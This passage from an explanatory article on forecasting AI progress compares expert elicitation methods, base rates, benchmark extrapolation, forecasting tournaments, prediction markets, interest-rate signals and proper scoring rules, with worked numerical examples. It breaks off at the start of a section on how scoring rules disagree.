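People also tend to think in round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first AI Impacts survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. The series that fits curves and then combines them gives a 50% date of 2136 for the same survey, or 120 years away. The extra 20 years come from how the analysts combined the answers.

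Asking for quantiles also shows how unsure each expert is, while best guesses alone show only how much experts disagree. Total variance is the average variance within each expert's forecast plus the variance between the experts' means. Murphy and colleagues estimate that in LEAP the variance within forecasts accounts for 49% of the total and the variance between experts for 51%, so the spread of best guesses alone would miss about half of the uncertainty.

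Before asking for forecasts, the interviewer can train people on questions with known answers. She might ask for 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as the number of employees at a company, and then reveal the true values. Someone whose ranges contain only 12 of the true values should widen them, because a calibrated person would get 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 attempts. Training helps, at least on geopolitical questions. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of instruction in probability and forecasting improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments.

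### Delphi and IDEA

Experts can learn from one another, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or most talkative person may decide the result. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange information without letting one person dominate. A facilitator collects estimates and reasons from each expert separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers change little between rounds. The median of the last round is the group's forecast.

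Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Final agreement is not in itself a sign of accuracy, because people may move towards the median just because it is the median. Delphi improves accuracy if the participants who know least change their estimates most.

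Several teams have used the method on AI, mostly to assess risks rather than timelines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts set priorities among AI risks, which can show where they agree but produces no forecasts to score. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) broke cyberattacks into steps and had a Delphi panel give numerical estimates of how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change factors such as an attack's chance of success.

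IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets people talk.

1. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage for how sure she is that the truth lies in between.
2. The group sees all the estimates without names and discusses them, including whether everyone understood the question the same way.
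3. Each expert gives a second estimate in private.
4. The facilitator averages the second estimates, and nobody has to agree with the result.

The facilitator has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before averaging them, because one expert may be 60% sure of her range and another 90%. Suppose an expert's best guess is 18 and she is 60% sure the answer is between 10 and 30. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 34.

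Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 participants in eight groups to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the forecasts with the results. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and both improved after discussion. Because the study measured that improvement by comparing the same people's first and second estimates, part of it may have come from thinking about the question twice.

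### Cooke's test questions

Delphi and IDEA treat every expert alike, whereas the mathematician Roger Cooke's method first tests how well each one states their uncertainty. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the questions of interest and for ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the lowest quantile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the highest 5% of the time.

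With 20 test questions, the ideal counts are therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose Dana's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, while Emil's are 5, 5, 5 and 5, which means half of the true answers fell outside his 90% ranges. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the ideal counts by at least as much. It is about 0.97 for Dana and 0.0001 for Emil. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since any expert can capture the true answers by making the ranges wide enough. The analyst multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight.

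Colson and Cooke (2017) checked 33 applications of the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined judgements. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 applications on a score combining calibration and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, but equal weighting was better calibrated. Whether the method is worth the trouble therefore depends partly on how much a decision-maker gains from narrower but slightly less reliable ranges.

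Neither AI Impacts nor LEAP weights its published medians in this way, and the method would be awkward to apply to AI timelines. Experts already know most public benchmark results, so the test questions would have to be about unpublished ones. The score also assumes that the questions are independent. If AI outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions would provide about as much information as three independent ones, and Emil's score would rise from 0.0001 to roughly 0.4. The analyst couldn't tell whether Emil was overconfident or had misjudged a single trend that affected all the outcomes. Forecasting this year's revenues well may also be weak evidence that someone can forecast 2045.

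Cooke's method seems better suited to AI risk models, which need many smaller estimates. Some of these models are Bayesian networks, which break a disaster into linked events and need a probability for each event given its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes getting well-calibrated numbers for these networks from experts as an unsolved problem. It is difficult because an event with five yes-or-no causes needs 2⁵, or 32, separate probabilities, and because small biases multiply. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, it works about 8% of the time, but experts who say 70% for every step will put it at about 17%.

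### Starting from a base rate

Whatever the protocol, each expert has to come up with a number. Experienced forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for what is special about the case. The order matters because people who start with a vivid story about the case can easily neglect the base rate.

LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time the experts answered in 2025. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, chance of at least one more solution in 15 years, with or without AI. The experts' forecast is higher even though it counts only solutions in which AI plays a substantial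 part. The forecast could well be right, since the base rate comes from mathematicians working without modern AI, but an expert can use the comparison to see how much of her 60% has to come from AI's contribution.

A wrong starting figure can distort a forecast. When LEAP asked respondents to forecast the share of working hours assisted by generative AI, it told them the starting figure was 2%. A revised version of the underlying research later put the share at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Given that midpoint, an expert who had answered 18% would have answered 37% if she expected a ninefold increase, or 20% if she expected a rise of 16 percentage points.

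For AGI it isn't clear what to count. Under a simple rule due to Laplace, if something hasn't happened in n years of trying, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, there have been 70 years without AGI, so the chance in the next ten is 10/81, or 12%. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 10/25, or 40%. A forecaster who starts from either number at least makes her assumption visible, and she can average several such numbers if she can't choose among them.

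### Extrapolating in log-odds

Benchmark trends are a firmer starting point for short-run questions, as long as the forecaster extends them on a sensible scale. Suppose the best model scored 5% on a benchmark last year and scores 20% now. Extending the trend in percentage points adds 15 each year, which gives 35%, 50% and 65% for the next three years and an impossible score of more than 100% in the sixth.

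The alternative is to work with the odds of solving a problem, p / (1 − p), or with their logarithm, the log-odds. The odds grew by a factor of 4.75, from 5:95 (0.053) to 20:80 (0.25). Multiplying the odds by 4.75 each year is the same as adding 1.56 to the natural log-odds each year. The forecaster can convert odds o back into a score with the formula o / (1 + o).

| | Odds | Score by log-odds | Score by percentage points |
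|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 0.053 | 5% | 5% |
| Now | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| In one year | 1.19 | 54% | 35% |
| In two years | 5.6 | 85% | 50% |
| In three years | 26.8 | 96% | 65% |

The log-odds path rises fastest in the middle and flattens near the top, as it must on a test with a maximum score. Scores should follow roughly this shape if a model's chance of solving a problem depends on how far its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty, because a steady gain in ability then moves many problems from unlikely to likely at around the same time. Measuring in percentage points underestimates progress while scores are low, which is when people write most benchmark questions.

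Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, so the forecaster should fit the line to several and try a range of growth factors. Factors from 3 to 7 give a score between 43% and 64% next year, and she can use that range to set her quantiles. She should also allow for faulty answer keys, which can limit the highest possible score. If that limit is 90%, the odds become p / (0.9 − p), and the forecast for the third year falls from 96% to 87%.

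## Rewarding accuracy with tournaments and prediction markets

Researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey get $50 however accurate their forecasts are, so the payment gives them no reason to do research first. Tournaments and prediction markets give people a stronger reason to be accurate. A tournament ranks forecasters by their accuracy, and a prediction market lets them profit by trading against a price they think is wrong. Both have a good record on questions that resolve within months. AGI questions are harder, especially for markets, because traders may have to leave their money on a platform for ten years before being paid.

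### How a tournament works

The best-studied tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, asked five university teams to forecast geopolitical events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on how to make their forecasts more accurate.

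The organisers posted questions in batches, and the volunteers entered probabilities and revised them as often as they liked. Each volunteer's latest forecast counted every day until they changed it. When a question resolved, the organisers scored each day's forecast and averaged those scores. They then ranked the volunteers on a leaderboard by their average score across questions.

Daily scoring rewards people for being right early. Suppose a question stays open for ten days, and a forecaster says 60% for the first five and 90% for the last five. If the event happens, her squared error is 0.16 on each of the first five days and 0.01 on each of the last five, which averages 0.085. Someone who said 90% from the first day would get a better score of 0.01.

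Organisers also need a rule for skipped questions, or people could improve their averages by answering only the easy ones. The project gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of the active forecasters in their group, so they gained nothing by avoiding a hard one (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, *Crowd prediction systems*, 2024).

### Training, teaming and selecting the best

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways of improving forecasts that the project tested. Some volunteers took about 45 minutes of training in probability. Some worked in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the project named its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

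The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, which for a yes-or-no question is double the squared error.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
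| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks of a question, training reduced the score of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork reduced the score of untrained people by 18% (lower scores are more accurate). Superforecasters scored 32% below the trained teams. They were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last, when much of the uncertainty had usually gone.

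Mellers and colleagues assigned people to training and teams mostly at random, so those effects are probably causal. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because they were both more skilled and surrounded by skilled teammates, and the project had no group of top performers who kept working alone. Luck can't explain much of their lead. If they had only been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second. They didn't, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same result two years in a row.

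Looking 300 days ahead, these forecasters could also tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times, which described the 2015 research in September 2026. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is still short compared with most AGI timelines.

The project got these results without paying for accuracy. Everyone who made enough forecasts received the same gift certificate, worth $150 in the first year and $250 later. The only rewards for doing well were a place on the leaderboard and promotion to the elite teams.

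### Why a prize for first place backfires

Sponsors often prefer to offer a large prize to the winner, which encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose a tournament has one question and 21 entrants, who all think the event has a 60% chance. The entrant with the lowest squared error gets $1,000, and ties split the money. If everyone reports 60%, each gets about $48. If one entrant reports 100% instead, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, so her expected winnings are $600, even though her expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.40. Once the others notice, they will exaggerate too, and the sponsor will get forecasts that don't match what the entrants believe.

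Asking more questions weakens the temptation, because a reckless forecaster is unlikely to be lucky on a hundred of them. This helps less with AI questions, because their outcomes are correlated. An entrant who raises her probability on every question that fast progress would resolve as yes is making one big bet on fast progress, and if she is right she may beat everyone who reported honestly. The Good Judgment Project created a milder version of the same incentive by promoting the top 2% of its forecasters.

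A sponsor can fix this by paying for accuracy instead of rank. For example, it can pay each entrant $50, plus $50 times the other entrants' average squared error minus her own. These differences add up to zero, so the sponsor knows in advance that the total will be $50 per entrant. In the example above, an honest entrant expects $50 and one who reports 100% expects $42. An entrant can't affect the others' average, so she does best by minimising her own expected error, which she does by reporting what she believes.

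A sponsor who wants a single winner can hold a lottery and use the same formula to set the odds. Each entrant then has the best chance of winning if she reports what she believes, but working harder barely improves that chance. If she gets her squared error 0.05 below everyone else's, her chance rises from 4.8% to only 5.0%.

Hindustan Times reports that human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, share $5,000 in proportion to the points they earn. This removes most of the extra reward for coming first, but any rule that pays nothing to people with negative totals, rather than charging them, still encourages some gambling.

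### How a price comes to stand for a probability

In a prediction market, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" shares cost 60 cents and a trader gives the event a 70% chance, she expects to make 10 cents on each one she buys. Her buying pushes the "yes" price up, and people who think the event is less likely than the price implies push it down by buying "no" shares, until the two sides balance.

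That price is an average of the traders' beliefs, but the kind of average depends on how they bet. Suppose each trader has wealth w and belief π, the price is p, and she values money logarithmically, so that doubling her wealth is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. She will then want to hold

w(π − p) / (p(1 − p))

yes shares, with a negative number meaning no shares. The two sides balance when these holdings add up to zero, which happens when p equals the average belief weighted by wealth. If two traders with $100 each believe 20% and 30%, and a third with $600 believes 60%, the price is 51%, although the simple average of their beliefs is 37%.

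The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used this result to defend reading prices as probabilities. Charles Manski had shown that this reading can fail if traders ignore risk and bet everything they have, as Maresca (2026) recounts in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* If such traders have equal budgets, a price of 60% means only that 60% of them think the event is more than 60% likely, and their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. Real traders probably fall between these extremes, so a price is a reasonable but inexact guide to their average belief.

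Market prices have predicted well over short horizons. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 opinion polls across five US presidential elections, in which the market came closer to the result 74% of the time. But markets aren't always much more accurate than simpler methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which markets on sports and film revenues beat basic statistical models by only 3% to 6%. It argues that sport is an unusually hard test because leagues put great effort into keeping results unpredictable.

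### A market maker that always trades

On an ordinary exchange, a trader needs someone else to take the other side. If few people care about a question, she may find nobody, and the last price can stay out of date for weeks. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), in which a program run by the market's sponsor is always willing to trade. It keeps track of how many yes and no shares it has sold, q_yes and q_no, and calculates

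C = b · ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases C. The price of the next small fraction of a yes share is

e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

The sponsor chooses the number b, which sets how far the price moves with each purchase. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50% and C is 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader buys 50 yes shares. C rises to 97.4, so she pays about $28.10, or 56 cents a share, and the price moves to about 62%. If she thinks the probability is 62%, she should stop there, because another share would cost more than she expects it to pay.

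She makes $21.9 if the event happens and loses $28.1 if it doesn't. These amounts are 100 · ln(0.62/0.50) and 100 · ln(0.38/0.50), up to rounding, so her profit is 100 times the improvement in the log score from the old price to the new one. A trader with enough money who doesn't mind risk therefore does best by moving the price to her true belief.

The sponsor can lose at most $69.30, which is in effect the most it pays for the traders' information. If the event happens, the sponsor owes q_yes dollars and has collected C minus the initial 69.3. C is never smaller than q_yes, so the loss can't exceed $69.30, and the same argument applies if the event doesn't happen. A larger b makes the price harder to move but raises the maximum loss. With b at 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to 51%, and the sponsor could lose $693.

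The Good Judgment Project tested the LMSR against an ordinary exchange by randomly assigning about 1,300 people to one or the other. Atanasov and colleagues found that the LMSR's Brier score was 14% lower over 147 questions. The exchange did worst on questions with few traders and early in a question's run, though the researchers warn that this part of their analysis was exploratory. Most AGI questions have few traders and are still early in their run.

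### Why long-dated prices go wrong

Suppose a market asks whether some AI event will happen within ten years, and the price is 10%. A well-informed trader thinks the true probability is 1%. She can buy a "no" share for 90 cents and almost certainly collect $1 in ten years, but that is a return of only about 1.1% a year. If a government bond pays 4%, she will buy the bond instead of correcting the market price.

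If she can earn 4% elsewhere, she will buy "no" shares only if the "yes" price is above 33%, and "yes" shares only if it is below 0.7%, so she won't correct any price in between. The table shows the highest "yes" price that she will leave uncorrected. In the last column, the platform pays her 4% interest on her stake, and she spends the interest on more of the same shares.

| Years until the market resolves | Earns 4% elsewhere, no interest on stake | Earns 7% elsewhere, no interest on stake | Earns 7% elsewhere, 4% interest on stake |
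|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 19% | 29% | 14% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 26% |

People normally pay less than a dollar for a promise of a dollar in ten years. But platforms such as Polymarket let anyone exchange $1 for a "yes" share plus a "no" share, or the reverse, at any time, so the two prices add up to about $1. Any discount on the likely outcome therefore raises the price of the unlikely one, and with it the implied probability. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, the "no" shares traded at around 96 cents, which would naively imply a 4% chance that he would return.

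The same pressure pushes prices towards 50%. At a price of 20%, a trader who believes 22% expects a 10% return on the 20 cents she puts in. One who believes 18% expects only 2.5% on her 80 cents, so she is more likely to stay away. At high prices, people betting against the event expect the higher return. In a series of AGI markets with different deadlines, prices for early deadlines would tend to be too high and prices for late ones too low, so a timeline built from them would be wider than the one traders believe.

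Maresca describes a 2013 study by Page and Clemen that found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades on the former exchange Intrade. Prices were well calibrated near the end of a contract's life and biased towards 50% far from it. Far-off events are also harder to predict, so some of the bias might come from bad forecasting. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate this from the effect of discounting on Polymarket by measuring the discount on nearly certain contracts and then correcting prices for it. The correction removed 48% to 88% of the relationship between time and mispricing. That is probably an overestimate, because they left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining ones look safer than they did to traders at the time.

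*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a forum post, describes a similar problem in politics. As experts' rating of American democracy fell 14 points on a 100-point scale, the median of nine long-term markets on authoritarian capture moved only three percentage points. A rating isn't a probability, so the two needn't have moved together, but such a small change is also what we would expect if nobody had a reason to correct the prices.

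### Paying traders to wait

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on stakes. Kalshi, a US exchange and Polymarket's main rival, began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Polymarket pays 4% a year on certain contracts "to keep long-term pricing accurate". Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions, according to *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a post on Quantcha's trading blog. If the trader in the example could earn 4% elsewhere and also got 4% on her stake, buying "no" shares at 90 cents would be worthwhile. A trader who could earn 7% in the stock market would still not bet against a ten-year contract priced at 26% or less.

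Nobody can yet measure the effect on real long-term markets, because too few have opened and resolved since the interest payments began. Maresca simulated it with large language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, much less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth that the models invested from 17% to 62%. Interest plausibly has both effects in real markets, but a model prompted with a two-year wait may discount future payoffs less than a person who has to live through one, and most AGI markets take much longer than two years to resolve.

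Traders also cannot count on earning 4% interest until 2036, because Polymarket funds the payments from its own treasury and reserves the right to change the rate.

Platforms can also release money early. Suppose a market offers three answers for when AGI will arrive: by 2030 at 10 cents, from 2031 to 2040 at 30 cents, and later or never at 60 cents. A trader who believes in the last answer might buy "no" shares on the first two, for 90 and 70 cents. At least one must pay $1, and both do if the last answer is right, so the pair is worth $1 plus a "yes" share on "later or never". On some of its markets, Polymarket lets her exchange the pair for that dollar and "yes" share immediately, which reduces the money she has locked up from $1.60 to 60 cents. Gebele and Matthes find smaller discounts on markets with this feature.

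A sponsor could go further and pay out the contracts in units of a stock index fund, so that traders wouldn't give up any stock returns. But a fund unit might be worth far more with AGI than without it, which would distort the contract's price in a new way.

### AI markets in 2026

Kalshi and Polymarket together had passed $150 billion in lifetime trading volume by April 2026, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). Very little of that trading is on AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) counts a few dozen AI markets with about $25 million in total volume, mostly on which company will have the top model on a given date, while sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's volume. The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the volumes are easy to check.

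Low volume matters most in long-running markets, which are the ones that interest people who follow AGI. Among markets that might be useful for more than gambling, the article finds that higher volume went with higher accuracy only in those lasting 90 days or more. This correlation may arise because traders prefer easier questions, but it fits the LMSR experiment, in which thin trading did the most damage.

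Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets' central estimates for the arrival of AGI fall in the 2030s. Those dates deserve some scepticism, because prices on questions that resolve far in the future are pulled towards 50%. Using play money, as sites such as Manifold do, doesn't fully solve the problem, since a user who ties up her balance until 2035 can't use it to climb this year's rankings.

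Traders also have to consider who will settle the question. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI rely on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer, so traders have to predict popularity as much as ability. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. A dispute can go to a vote on UMA, the separate system that Polymarket uses to settle its markets. This method suits elections, where there is seldom much to dispute, but a price on AGI would partly reflect how traders expect those voters to define it. Polymarket also allows some markets to end in a split payout, and a trader who thinks this likely should move her price towards the expected split.

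Insiders can profit from markets on AI releases. An engineer who knows that her company will launch a model on Tuesday can pay 30 cents for shares that are almost sure to pay $1. Her trades make the price more accurate but take money from other traders, and outsiders who expect to lose to insiders will stop trading. She might also try to influence the launch date. Companies have their own reasons to be careful with prediction markets. Atanasov and colleagues quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, as saying that concerns about data were key to ending one of the company's internal markets, because the questions Google most wanted answered were so sensitive that the market might have broken insider-trading rules. Insider trading is less of a danger in a market on AGI by 2040, because a company insider may know about next year's models but not those of the late 2030s.

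Market prices can also understate the probability of catastrophic or transformative events, because a payout may be worth less if the event happens. Suppose traders give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and think its arrival would carry a 20% risk of a disaster that makes payouts worthless. A yes share then has a 40% chance of a usable payout, and a no share has a 50% chance. Traders would find the two equally attractive at a yes price of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. Similarly, if AGI went well but made everyone so rich that an extra dollar mattered only half as much, the price would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. In a market on human extinction, yes shares are worthless whatever happens, so their price should be close to zero however high the risk is.

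### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond markets are much bigger than prediction markets, and bonds already run for 30 years. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether investors expected the AI to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more. A standard approximation is

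r = ρ + θg + h

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and h is the yearly risk of extinction. Long-term real rates were low at the time, and the three economists concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

This conclusion is consistent with investors being nearly certain that AGI is decades away, but also with their giving it a fair chance of coming soon. Suppose θ is 1, there is no impatience or extinction risk, and consumption grows by 2% a year without transformative AI and by an average of 13% a year over the next 30 years with it. If investors are sure it won't come, the 30-year rate is 2%. If they give it a 10% chance, the rate is only 2.3%, and even a 50% chance raises it only to 4.2%. The effect is small because a bond is worth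 most to investors if they stay relatively poor, so its price depends mostly on that outcome. A 10% chance of extinction over the 30 years would add another 0.35 percentage points. Government deficits, ageing populations and central banks can easily cause changes of that size.

The argument also assumes that the people who will gain from AI set bond prices. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, and if enough of them do, rates could fall even while growth expectations rise. Investors who expect AGI soon also can't easily move prices to match their view. They can bet on rising rates, but, as in the 2035 market above, they may collect their winnings only when money matters much less to them.

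Later evidence suggests that the link between interest rates and expectations of advanced AI is even weaker. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Standard theory implies that investors became less optimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes, which would be an odd reaction to impressive new models. The finding is tentative because there were few releases and other news moved bonds in the same weeks. But rates clearly didn't jump whenever AI advanced, and for now they are a poor source of AGI probabilities.

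### Markets against polls of forecasters

Sponsors who want a probability can run a prediction market or a prediction poll, which asks forecasters for probabilities and combines them. In 2017, Atanasov and other members of the Good Judgment Project published the first large experiment comparing the two, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade on an ordinary exchange or answer polls, and asked about 261 events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

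Atanasov and colleagues made the comparison again in 2024, this time using the more accurate LMSR for the markets. They also compared large crowds of ordinary forecasters with groups of superforecasters less than a third as large. The table gives Brier scores for 136 questions, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
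| Team poll, weighted and recalibrated | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Choosing better forecasters lowered the score by about 21%, far more than choosing a poll over a market did. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' answers beat the most sophisticated combination of everyone else's by 15%. Polls beat markets by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight lead for markets to a lead of about 0.035 for polls. The superforecasters' half of this comparison is less reliable because they had partly chosen which system to join.

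Much of the remaining gap came from prices that were too close to 50%. When the researchers pushed the superforecasters' market prices away from 50%, by an amount that had worked the year before, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, almost matching the poll's.

Polls are also better than markets for a sponsor who wants to identify good forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's profit for the year. But the very best traders were as accurate as the best poll forecasters when the project later put them in the same teams.

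None of these experiments involved real money or AGI, and half the questions closed within 82 days. The 2017 result on long questions gives some reason to prefer polls for distant events. Another reason is that forecasters in a poll don't have to lock up money while they wait for the outcome.

A sponsor can also run a market and ask traders to state their own probabilities. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was more accurate than using prices alone. This could help most in markets on AGI, where a trader who believes the probability is 1% may not want to lock up 90 cents for ten years to correct a 10% price, but can still report that belief.

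## Scoring forecasts and measuring a track record

The Good Judgment Project could compare polls with markets only because it scored every forecast by the same formula, called a scoring rule. How much a track record shows about a forecaster's skill depends on the scoring rule, the choice of questions and the links between their outcomes.

### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, introduced the rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score. The Good Judgment Project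 kept his scale, but the Brier scores below run from 0 to 1.

The log score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

For dates and quantities there is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the forecast as a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores:

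CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most x, and y is the true answer. 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by 2028, 75% by 2029 and 100% by 2030, and it arrives in 2028. With one threshold per year, she scores 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² + 0, or 0.375 years. A forecaster who was certain of 2030 would score 2 years, the size of his error.

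When a quantity grows by doubling, as METR's time horizons do, scoring forecasts by absolute error penalises the same proportional error more at larger values. A forecast of 32 hours when the answer is 16 gets 16 times the penalty of a forecast of 2 hours when the answer is 1, although both are one doubling too high. Measuring the error on the logarithm of the quantity gives both forecasts the same penalty.

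Surveys such as LEAP collect only a few quantiles, but these can be scored too. For a 25% quantile, the penalty can be 0.25 for each unit by which the answer lies above the estimate and 0.75 for each unit by which it lies below. Forecasters then minimise their expected penalty by giving the value that they think the answer has a 25% chance of falling below. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used a rule of this family.

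### Why honest forecasts score best

Brier's aim was to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing something other than what they expected because it would score better. A rule that prevents this is called proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. For the Brier score, the proof takes three lines. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is

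q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The second term is the loss she expects even when she reports honestly, because the event is uncertain.

Scoring by absolute error can reward a forecaster for misreporting her belief. If she believes an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability p, her expected absolute error is 0.3 + 0.4p, so she does best by reporting 0%.

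The same problem affects a newer measure, the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. It is easier to read than the Brier score, since 100% means perfect foresight and 50% is what someone gets by always saying 50%. They claim it is also proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a reader's comment under the post correctly disputes this. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes 30% expects to score 70% if she reports 0% and only 58% if she is honest. This incentive to exaggerate weakens over many independent questions, but not if all the answers depend on whether AI progress is fast, because they then behave much like one question. The index is fine for presenting results, but a sponsor should base prizes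 on the Brier score itself.

### When the rules disagree

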